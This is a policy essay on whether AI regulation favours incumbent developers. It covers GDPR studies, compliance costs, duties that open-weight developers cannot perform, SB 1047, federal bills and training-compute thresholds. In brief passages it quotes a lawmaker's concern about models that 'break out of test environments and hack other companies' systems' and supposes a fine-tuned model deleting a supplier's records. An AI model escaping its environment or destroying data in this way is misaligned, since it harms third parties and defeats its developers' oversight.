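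A third study did have a control group, and its results are less consistent with the idea that Google gained from the law. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, compared 294 publishers inside and outside the EU until December 2019. They counted trackers, the pieces of supplier software that record what visitors do. Both groups added trackers, but EU publishers had about four fewer each, or 15 percent, than if they had kept pace with the non-EU group. Providers with high market shares accounted for about 2.4 of those four, so the law reduced the use of large suppliers as well. One weakness of the comparison is that the non-EU publishers started with 9 trackers each, against 17 for the EU group, and then doubled their number. In a larger panel of 29,735 publishers, the effect shrinks to about one tracker.

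The GDPR seems to have changed little about tracking in phone apps. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in how trackers were distributed across apps in the UK Google Play store. Google and Facebook dominated, and many smaller advertising companies remained.

The GDPR probably gave Google a short-lived advantage over other suppliers, though it lasted longer in advertising than elsewhere. The evidence for a permanent gain is weak.

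### Small websites and new apps

The GDPR may have hurt small websites for longer than small suppliers. According to *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021), the least popular sites in each industry had lost up to 21 percent of their visits 18 months after the GDPR took effect, while sites in the sixth to ninth deciles of the ranking had lost 10 to 12 percent. Traffic became more concentrated on popular sites, and this effect was strongest in months three to nine but still present after 18 months. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which covered 5,790 websites, also found that small sites were more vulnerable.

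*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It reports that about a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the missing launches included apps that people would have wanted. Developers cannot tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so a cost that prevents about half of all launches also prevents many successful ones.

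The claim about disappearing apps is doubtful. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) objects that Janßen and colleagues had no control group and omitted a key variable, Google's own removal of apps. Google began removing outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale in 2018, after letting them accumulate for ten years. Apple had removed such apps all along, and its store saw no comparable drop, going from about 2.03 million apps in the second quarter of 2018 to 1.96 million in the third.

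The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss because new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half, from roughly 200,000 a quarter. But the decline started before the law took effect, so developers may have been planning ahead, or something else may have deterred them. The best direct evidence is a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had built an app and then decided not to launch it. The survey missed developers who had already quit, so the true figures may be higher. It shows that the GDPR stopped some launches, but it cannot confirm that the law stopped half of them.

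### What the GDPR cost firms of different sizes

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of complying with the GDPR from seven years of records at a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than comparable American firms.

Demirer and colleagues inferred from the size of these cuts how much more expensive the law had made data. They assumed that European and American firms' technology would have developed in the same way without the law. They estimated that the cost of data rose by 22 percent on average, and by 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms, about twice the 14 percent increase for the largest.

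The effect on total costs was much smaller. For software firms, the most affected group, the calculation has three steps:

1. The GDPR made data 28 percent more expensive.
2. Firms spend far more on computing than on storing data, so the combined cost of the two rose by only 5.3 percent.
3. That combined cost is about 12 percent of a software firm's spending, so total costs rose by about 0.6 percent.

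The increase was 0.16 percent for service firms and 0.08 percent for manufacturers. By the same arithmetic, the smallest software firms would have had a disadvantage of roughly 0.3 percent of total costs against the largest. A difference of that size would rarely decide whether a firm survives.

These figures cover only costs that grow with the amount of data, not fixed costs such as appointing a data protection officer. Fixed costs do the most to limit how many firms a market can support. Surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite put the full cost of compliance at $1.7 million for a small or medium-sized business and $70 million for a large one. Compliance would have taken a smaller share of the large company's revenue if that revenue was more than about forty times the smaller one's. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, describes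 a study in which 12 practitioners suggested in interviews that compliance was "reasonable and doable" for large organisations but risked alienating smaller ones that lacked the resources.

### Compliance work in the United States

Across American regulation as a whole, the smallest firms do not carry the heaviest burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of a firm's wage bill pays for following government rules, using data on the jobs at individual workplaces and descriptions of the tasks in each job. The average share was between 1.3 and 3.3 percent from 2002 to 2014, and the total was $239 billion in 2014.

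The share of wages that firms spend on regulatory compliance rises with firm size and then falls. Trebbi and Zhang report, in the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, that this share is about 47 percent higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. It is also 18 percent higher at mid-sized firms than at large ones, according to *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, a summary of the research in The Regulatory Review. If the smallest firms spent 2 percent of their wages on compliance, mid-sized firms would spend 2.9 percent and the largest 2.5 percent.

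Fixed costs can explain the fall from mid-sized to large firms, because a large firm spreads them over more workers. The figure may be low for the smallest firms because the rules require less of them and officials enforce the rules less strictly against them. This supports the exemption argument, since it suggests lawmakers often manage to spare small firms. It also suggests that the burden is heaviest for companies that have outgrown the exemptions but are still too small to spread the fixed costs. Some firms respond by not growing, as French companies do when they stay just below a staff threshold. An AI law that exempts only developers below a low revenue threshold could put a developer the size of Z.ai among the companies with the heaviest burden.

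The American figures leave out firms that closed or never opened because of regulation, as well as compliance work done by outside lawyers and accountants. A research brief from the Cato Institute cites industry surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. But those are averages for whole industries, and a ten-person firm without a compliance officer might outsource nearly all of its compliance work.

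### Approval before sale

Pre-market approval is the closest parallel to licensing AI models because, unlike the GDPR, it requires a firm to get a regulator's permission before launching a product. In the United States, makers of high-risk medical devices need this approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in review than later devices of that kind. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds more than 7 percent to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to be the first to enter a new category. This may be because waiting hurts firms with little cash, but small firms might also hold back because they cannot afford the research. The study doesn't show how many small firms would have gone first if approval hadn't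 been required.

Review times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell considerably once the agency published guidelines on what it wanted to see. If AI licensing worked the same way, the first model with a new capability would take longest to review, because officials would have to work out how to test it. Open-weight developers a few months behind the frontier could then use the tests officials had developed for closed models, but a small developer with a new kind of model would have no existing tests to use.

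### Rules that new firms survived

In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Advertising technology firms predicted that this would seriously harm developers. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) compared Apple's store with Google's, which had not adopted the rule, in the 18 months around the change. Fewer new apps appeared at first, but the total number soon recovered, and the dip did not come from more developers leaving. Apps that launched after the change performed better than older ones.

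This is a cleaner test than the before-and-after studies of the GDPR, because Google's store shows what might have happened without the rule. Apple's rule was a private company's policy, though. It restricted the data developers could use for advertising but, unlike the GDPR, did not require them to appoint a data protection officer or expose them to fines of 4 percent of revenue. Developers adapted to the loss of data, so if the GDPR did permanently reduce the number of new apps, paperwork and legal risk are more likely causes than the limits on data.

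The GDPR also created business for new companies. Many websites began to use consent tools, the software behind the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept cookies. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) reports that one company, Iubenda, served more than 40 percent of the websites that had a consent tool before the GDPR. Cookiebot and OneTrust then entered the market and quickly eroded its lead, and Google entered in 2020. Mandatory AI testing could create a similar market for testing companies, but developers would still have to pay for the tests.

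### What carries over to AI models

The GDPR placed many of its duties on businesses that used a technology, but the concentration appeared among the companies that supplied it. Peukert and colleagues point out that a website could share legal responsibility for a supplier's violations, so using an unfamiliar supplier was a risk. AI laws that regulate uses could have the same effect. If a hospital has to answer for errors in the model it uses, it has a reason to buy from OpenAI instead of a startup, and an even stronger reason to avoid an open-weight model with no company behind it.

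A rule on model makers does not give the hospital that reason. It might even help unknown developers, because a model that had passed an official test would be easier to trust. That benefit is plausible but has little evidence behind it, since none of these studies tested it.

The app studies are more informative about small models than about large ones. Like apps, modified versions of existing models are cheap to make and numerous, and nobody knows in advance which will be useful. A compliance bill of a few thousand euros could stop many of them, including some useful ones, but it would be tiny compared with Moonshot's training costs.

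In the German survey, 38 percent of app developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen under the GDPR. A university or other developer that earns nothing from releasing a model has no such revenue to lose. But it also has no income from the release to pay for compliance, and it can avoid the whole cost by keeping the model private. The same compliance cost might therefore prevent more free releases than paid ones. Companies that publish weights to support another business, as Nvidia does to sell chips, are less likely to be deterred.

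Published weights also make a developer's exit less damaging than it was for apps. When a developer removes an app from a store, new users can no longer get it there. Copies of an open-weight model stay on other people's computers, and hosting companies can keep selling access unless the law also stops them. Regulation would mainly reduce the number of new models, and users would notice the effect as the old ones fell behind.

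The GDPR's temporary effects are more worrying for AI because AI changes quickly. Website suppliers regained most of their lost ground in about six months, which would not count as entrenchment in a slow-changing market. But in AI, a six-month delay for open models alone would widen a three-month gap with the frontier to nine months. At its August rate of sales, Anthropic would take in more than $32 billion in those six months, and it could spend some of that on training its next model.

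## Duties that developers of open-weight models cannot perform

Some legal duties, such as shutting down a model, assume that the developer still controls it. Developers who publish a model's weights give up that control, because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Exemptions, subsidies and shared tools can lower the cost of compliance, but they do not make such a duty possible to perform. Amazon and a student who both publish weights are equally unable to comply, while a startup that keeps its model on its own servers can.

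A law that imposes one of these duties without an exception effectively bans publishing weights. The developer can keep the model closed, release it where the law does not apply, or break the law.

### Eight duties compared

| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | Possible, and the developer can limit access if later tests go badly | Possible, but the tests must allow for users modifying the model |
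| Documentation | Possible | Possible |
| Incident reports | The developer can search its own records | The developer can report only what it hears about |
| Usage monitoring | Possible | Possible only on the developer's own service |
| Customer checks | Possible before granting access | Possible at first download, but recipients can pass on copies |
| Updating safeguards | The change reaches every user at once | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies stay in use |
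| Withdrawal or shutdown | Possible | Possible on the developer's own servers, impossible elsewhere |
| Liability for modified versions | The developer can inspect or refuse modifications | The developer can pay for the harm but cannot prevent the modification |

Developers of open-weight models can test and document their models, because both are done before publication. But their tests have to be harsher, because they can't rely on filters to block dangerous requests, as closed developers can, and must assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, then tested that copy. This kind of test costs more than an ordinary one.

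Documentation duties can include parts that make little sense for open weights. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier models, would require large developers to publish, among other things, how they protect their weights against theft and how they respond to incidents, according to a July summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). Protecting weights against theft matters only until they are released. The developer of an open-weight model can still write the document truthfully, even if the section on responding to incidents is short.

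The developer of an open-weight model can easily comply with a duty to report the incidents it learns about, but not with a duty to report every incident involving the model, because it has no record of what people do with their copies.

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers of open-weight models can perform these duties, so the complaint that compliance is impossible is weak against the core of those laws. It matters more for proposals that would require developers to keep control of a model after release.

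The clearest example is monitoring for misuse. Moonshot can monitor the service it runs, but not copies of its models that other people run. Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), which need not be online. The developer could add software that reports on users, but users could delete it.

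Customer checks also fail, because checking who first downloads a model does not control who ends up using it. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within about a week somebody had posted them publicly.

A developer that finds a weakness in its model can publish a corrected version, but the people who most want to exploit the weakness have the least reason to install the correction. The developer can do better by acting before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

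Liability differs from the other duties because a developer can always satisfy it by paying, but an insurer would have trouble pricing the risk because there are so many modified versions. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026 version) cites Hugging Face's August count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Alibaba spent one hour checking each, the work would take 75 people a full year and would still miss every unpublished version.

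Companies that host an open-weight model can perform some duties that its developer cannot. A host can monitor requests, check customers and stop offering the model. Duties on hosts work best for the largest models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each, more than forty times what a laptop with 32 gigabytes has, so most people will use K3 through a host. A criminal group could avoid hosts by renting enough hardware, and people can run small models without a host. Duties on hosts would also add costs per request, which can disadvantage small hosts.

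### SB 1047 and its amendments

California's SB 1047 covered only frontier models, but it still provoked a fierce dispute over open weights. Open-weight models available at the time were exempt. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. Critics worried that the next generation of open-weight models would cross that threshold.

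California's SB 1047, as introduced in February 2024, required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model, including its copies and derivatives. The wording did not clearly limit this duty to computers that the developer controlled. Read broadly, it also applied to copies that other people had downloaded, which the developer could not shut down, so no developer could have published a covered model's weights without risking a violation.

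The legislature narrowed the definition that summer. In the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The duty therefore did not extend to downloaded copies, which were outside the developer's control. This change made it possible for developers to comply, but it left the state with no way to stop a dangerous model that was already public.

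The bill's treatment of derivative models was harder to fix. At first, the original developer remained responsible for derivatives no matter how much someone else had changed them. Amendments in June and August limited this responsibility, and under the final text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it.

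That limit was about five times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for the entire training of Kimi K2.5, so almost every fine-tune would have fallen below it and remained the original developer's responsibility.

Before release, the original developer had to take "reasonable care" to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer of an open-weight model could try to meet this standard by testing fine-tuned copies, as OpenAI later did. But it could not know in advance whether a court would accept thorough testing as enough, or decide that no amount of care makes publication reasonable if users can remove the safeguards in an afternoon.

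The critics were right about the shutdown clause as first written, and the legislature agreed. After the amendments, they still objected to the legal uncertainty, which would not have made compliance impossible but could have been a large burden for a company deciding whether to publish a model that earns it little. Because of the veto, no court interpreted the standard. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that safety and liability provisions were dropped from the vetoed bill's successor, SB 53, after the technology industry lobbied.

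### The SAFE AI Act draft

The same two issues have returned in Congress with the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026. The discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Critics say the act would require permission to publish a model and make developers liable for what others later do by fine-tuning it.

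The charge that developers would need government permission to release models is partly right. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a system in which government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues reserve the term "licensing regime" for a different bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before any advanced model is released.

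The difference between a licensing law and one that doesn't make developers wait for an answer matters most when the reviewing office is slow. But the two may feel much the same to a developer of an open-weight model. Officials who change their minds can halt a closed model after release, but they can't recall open weights, so a cautious official would want longer tests for open models and would block more of them.

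The draft would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model. This power would take effect almost immediately after enactment, while most other measures would wait 18 months. An order could stop the developer and American hosts from serving the model, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. To avoid repeating the mistake in SB 1047's original version, the law would have to limit the developer's duty under such an order to systems the developer controls.

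On fine-tunes, Hashim and colleagues describe liability for unintended actions that developers' models take against third parties. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs gives the example of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In that case, the developer is running its own model and there is no fine-tuner to blame.

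If a criminal fine-tunes an open-weight model to attack banks, the attack is what the criminal intended, so liability for unintended actions may not apply. If a retailer fine-tunes the same model to handle orders and it deletes a supplier's records, nobody intended the deletion, and the original developer's liability depends on whether the retailer's version still counts as the developer's model. The critics' objection is strongest in this second case, because the accident could result from the retailer's training, the developer's, or both. A threshold like SB 1047's for when a modified model stops counting as the original developer's would settle who is responsible, but one set that high would leave the original developer responsible for nearly all of these accidents.

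The sponsors reply that the bill concerns frontier models and the labs that build them, although their announcement gives no compute or revenue figure. Maloy argues that the companies building the most powerful systems should "show they've done their homework" before those systems are widely used, and the sponsors promise due process. Their reply addresses the concern about small developers if the bill's thresholds match this stated scope, but it does not address the concern about openness, which is absent from the announcement. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking comments on the text.

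### How penalties change a developer's choice to publish

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer and a second company that fine-tunes the developer's model for a particular use. A regulator sets an openness standard and a penalty for models that fall short of it. The penalty represents the cost of rules from which open models are exempt, as some are under the EU's AI Act.

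The developer picks a level of openness, ω, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public). The second company then improves the model's performance from α₀ to α₁, which is cheaper when the model is more open:

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model and c is the cost of running the model. The developer's profit is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

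where it pays p only if ω is below θ. In the first term, ε measures the reputation and other indirect benefits that an open model brings in place of direct sales. The second term is the cost of preparing an open release, and the third is the cost of running the model for customers.

Take a strong model with α₀ = 1, δ = ε = 0.5 and c = 0.1. Keeping δ fixed for simplicity, the formulas give these results:

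| Openness standard | Penalty | Developer's best choice | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Keep the model almost entirely closed | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Stay closed and pay | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Open the model just enough to comply | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Withdraw the model | 0 |

Raising the standard slightly, from 0.5 to 0.6, makes the first company withdraw instead of complying, which leaves the second company with no model to build on. Regulators who demand too much openness can therefore end up with fewer models.

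In this model the penalty falls on closed developers, whereas critics fear that shutdown duties and liability would burden open ones. The same formulas can show what happens when the burden falls on open models. A weaker AI model, with α₀ = 0.2 and everything else unchanged, earns 0.125 if fully open and 0.08 if almost closed, so its developer releases it openly. If open release carried a burden of more than 0.045, the developer would do better to close the model. The public would lose an open model, but a count of firms would show no change because the developer would stay in business, still earning 0.08.

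Qiu and colleagues model only one developer, so their analysis cannot show whether an incumbent gains from that loss. They also leave out harm from misuse. Their prediction that stronger models will be more closed fits Moonshot less well than it fits OpenAI and Google, which publish the weights of weaker models but keep their flagships closed.

### When incumbents restrict openness themselves

Xu and colleagues analyze competition between an incumbent AI developer and a newcomer. The incumbent chooses its fee and how much technical information to make public. A customer then builds a product on the incumbent's AI model and can switch to the newcomer's in a second period.

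Openness affects the incumbent in two ways. It makes the customer's work cheaper now, which increases use of the model. But published tools and settings also make it easier to adapt the newcomer's model later. Against this, the customer gradually learns how to get good results from the incumbent's model, and that experience is a reason to stay. Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is:

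- When learning is weak, the incumbent opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave.
- When learning is stronger, the incumbent keeps the high fee but holds back information, so that switching costs more.
- When learning is very strong, the incumbent cuts its fee to build up the customer's experience, and can then afford to be more open again.

In the main version of the model, the newcomer enters whatever the incumbent does, so withholding information keeps customers from switching but does not prevent entry. This can still seriously harm competition, because a rival without customers may not last.

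Forcing the incumbent to be fully open does not always help. If the incumbent was charging a low fee to keep the customer, the requirement makes keeping the customer impossible, so the incumbent raises its fee while it still can. The customer may then invest less in its product at first, despite having better information. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss exceeds the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to the newcomer's model.

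The middle strategy matters most for the entrenchment argument. An incumbent that wants to hold back information loses little from a law that makes publishing risky, and gains if the law stops its rivals from publishing. The model does not show how often incumbents are in this position, but it suggests that a regulator should consider how easily customers can switch suppliers as well as how many developers there are.

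### The case for treating open weights differently

Defenders of stricter duties can accept all of this and still think the burden is fair. A developer that gives up the ability to correct its mistakes creates a risk that other developers do not, and the law often imposes stricter duties on people who do riskier things.

Suppose a model turns out to have an ability that lets users do $10 million of damage a month. If the developer of a closed model blocks that ability after a week, the damage is about $2.3 million. If an open-weight model with the same ability stays in use for two years, the damage is $240 million. The expected harm from publishing the weights would be about a hundred times greater, even if the models were equally capable and their developers equally careful.

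Amodei writes in the July statement that open-weight models potentially present a higher risk than closed ones. A coalition of technology companies had argued in an open letter that month that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise these risks, but that does not affect whether the asymmetry he describes is real.

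The letter's side has a better case on software. A defender can use an open-weight model to find and fix flaws in private code without sending that code to a supplier. Leading open-weight models also trail closed ones by several months in cyberattack skills, which gives defenders with access to the closed models some time to prepare. The argument that a release cannot be undone is also weaker when an equally capable model is already public, because another such model adds little danger.

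The inability to recall released weights therefore justifies heavier duties for models with dangerous abilities, especially abilities that no public model has yet. It does not justify them for a model that translates recipes, because its developer will never need to recall it. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The safety reply therefore supports some frontier-only rules well but offers only weak support for regulating all models.

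A duty to achieve a result is better supported than a duty to use a particular method. A law could require that no developer's model, in the form people receive it, give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Closed developers could meet that standard with filters, while developers of open-weight models would have to remove the ability itself. The burden would be unequal, but both could comply. A law that required every developer to maintain a filter would forbid open weights even for models with nothing dangerous to filter.

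The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour for American open-weight models, which would protect developers from liability if they meet stated conditions. If developers could meet those conditions before releasing a model, for example by testing fine-tuned copies, the safe harbour would remove much of the uncertainty that SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard left. But the conditions could become outdated, and the safe harbour would then protect a developer that met them while ignoring a new danger.

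### Foreign weights and domestic rules

American regulators can stop Amazon from publishing a model far more easily than they can stop Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, and they cannot delete the copies of Kimi that Americans have already downloaded. If domestic developers face duties they cannot perform, customers who want open weights will turn to foreign models. Hedlin argues that unless the United States makes safer open-weight models a national priority, it will cede the global ecosystem to China.

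Chinese companies already supply most of the strongest open-weight models, so many customers would barely notice the loss of American ones. When Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available to download for almost four weeks and was about three months ahead on Raschka's measure. Blocking Ergo would have done little to limit anyone's access to general capability.

Losing American open-weight models would mainly affect customers who cannot use Chinese ones, such as a defence contractor whose client forbids them. These customers would have to buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The same rule could thus strengthen American incumbents among these customers and Chinese developers among the rest.

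The US government could respond by banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposes this because, he argues, people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He writes that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without reducing the danger of misuse. It would also deprive many startups of models they now depend on.

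Controls can work better on transfers of physical goods. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Amodei favours restricting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would slow the training of models that American law cannot reach. It would also slow foreign competitors, including those whose open-weight models hold down prices in the United States.

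Domestic rules would matter much more if an American company wanted to publish weights well ahead of anything available abroad. A test could then give defenders time by keeping a dangerous new ability off the internet until foreign developers caught up, which might currently take three to eight months. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, since China has its own reasons to fear them.

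## Which developers a frontier threshold covers and exempts

The exemption argument depends on small developers falling below the threshold. Supporters of frontier-only rules often state this as fact. When Representative Scott Franklin and five colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, Franklin said it focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", not startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Most of these thresholds count training compute, so a short calculation can estimate which models cross them.

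### Working out a model's training compute

Language models learn from text split into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A good approximation for the compute this takes is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, it does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

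Three of Meta's Llama models show the range. The rental costs are estimates based on Nvidia H100 chips, the type Meta used for the largest model, running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed and rented at $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of renting chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | $0.12 million |
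| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $9 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $53 million |

Lawmakers have set thresholds at 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The smallest of these models falls below all three. The middle one exceeds 10²³, where the European Commission starts to treat a model as "general-purpose" and applies some lighter duties. Only the largest exceeds 10²⁵, and it used less than two fifths of the compute needed to reach 10²⁶. Meta would have had to train it on 41 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, at a rental cost of about $140 million.

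Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30.5 trillion tokens over two stages. The formula gives 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴. Counting all the parameters by mistake would give 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wrongly suggest that American frontier laws cover the model.

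The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. That stage used to take little compute, but xAI said that for Grok 4 it took about as much as initial training. If Moonshot had done the same, Kimi K2.5's total would double to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be just over the European threshold but only about an eighth of the American one.

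### What the laws and bills require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can argue that a model above this threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, for example because many businesses use the model.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times higher. They require every developer of a frontier model to publish some information about it and report serious incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks.

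Members of Congress have proposed several versions of the same idea. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed on 3 December.

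| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a transparency report, report incidents within 15 days |
| | The same, with annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework |
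| New York RAISE Act | The same two tiers | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents; the upper tier also files ownership details |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same two tiers | Similar to New York's, plus independent audits for the upper tier |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with revenue above $50 million | Publish a transparency report, report incidents within 15 days |
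| | The same, with revenue above $500 million | Also publish a framework and hire a licensed verifier, who reports every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a transparency report, report incidents |
| | The same, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Also publish a framework, pass an annual audit and register |
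| | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier models | Government evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | The most advanced models | Get approval before release |

As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, the state laws apply a revenue test only to the upper tier, while the June draft applied one to both tiers. Under the draft, a company with less than $50 million in revenue would have had no frontier duties, whatever models it trained.

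The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), removed that floor and requires anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and risks. This costs little compared with training the model. The Future Society puts the cost of documentation and quality management, which is more than the bill requires of the lowest tier, at €360,000, or about 0.3 percent of a $140 million training run.

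The penalties could matter more than the paperwork. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer with $20 million in annual revenue could in theory owe all of it for publishing a report 20 days late. California's civil penalties apply only to the upper tier.

The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending any frontier developer's model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a risk of more than 50 deaths in a single incident, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. A suspension would do the most harm to a startup with only one product.

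The July bill's second tier looks as if it depends on revenue, but spending is what really counts. The bill adds up revenue over three years, so $50 million works out at less than $17 million a year. Few companies that spend $1 billion on AI over the same period would earn so little. The change from the June draft therefore moves some mid-sized companies up and others down:

- A developer with annual revenue of $100 million that spends $400 million a year on AI would have been in the lower tier in June. In July it moves up a tier and needs an annual audit.
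- A developer with annual revenue of $600 million that spends $250 million a year on AI would have been in the upper tier in June. In July it drops to the lowest tier, because its spending adds up to only $750 million.

The bill lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can require a new transparency report. Because Moonshot sells access to a model before publishing its weights, it might have to publish two reports for any model above the threshold. The second could reuse most of the first but would need to address what users might do once they can modify the model.

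The bills now before Congress go further. Hashim and colleagues say the bills share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act draft has it too. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. A developer above the threshold might now have to comply with federal rules and those of three states, although much of the paperwork would overlap.

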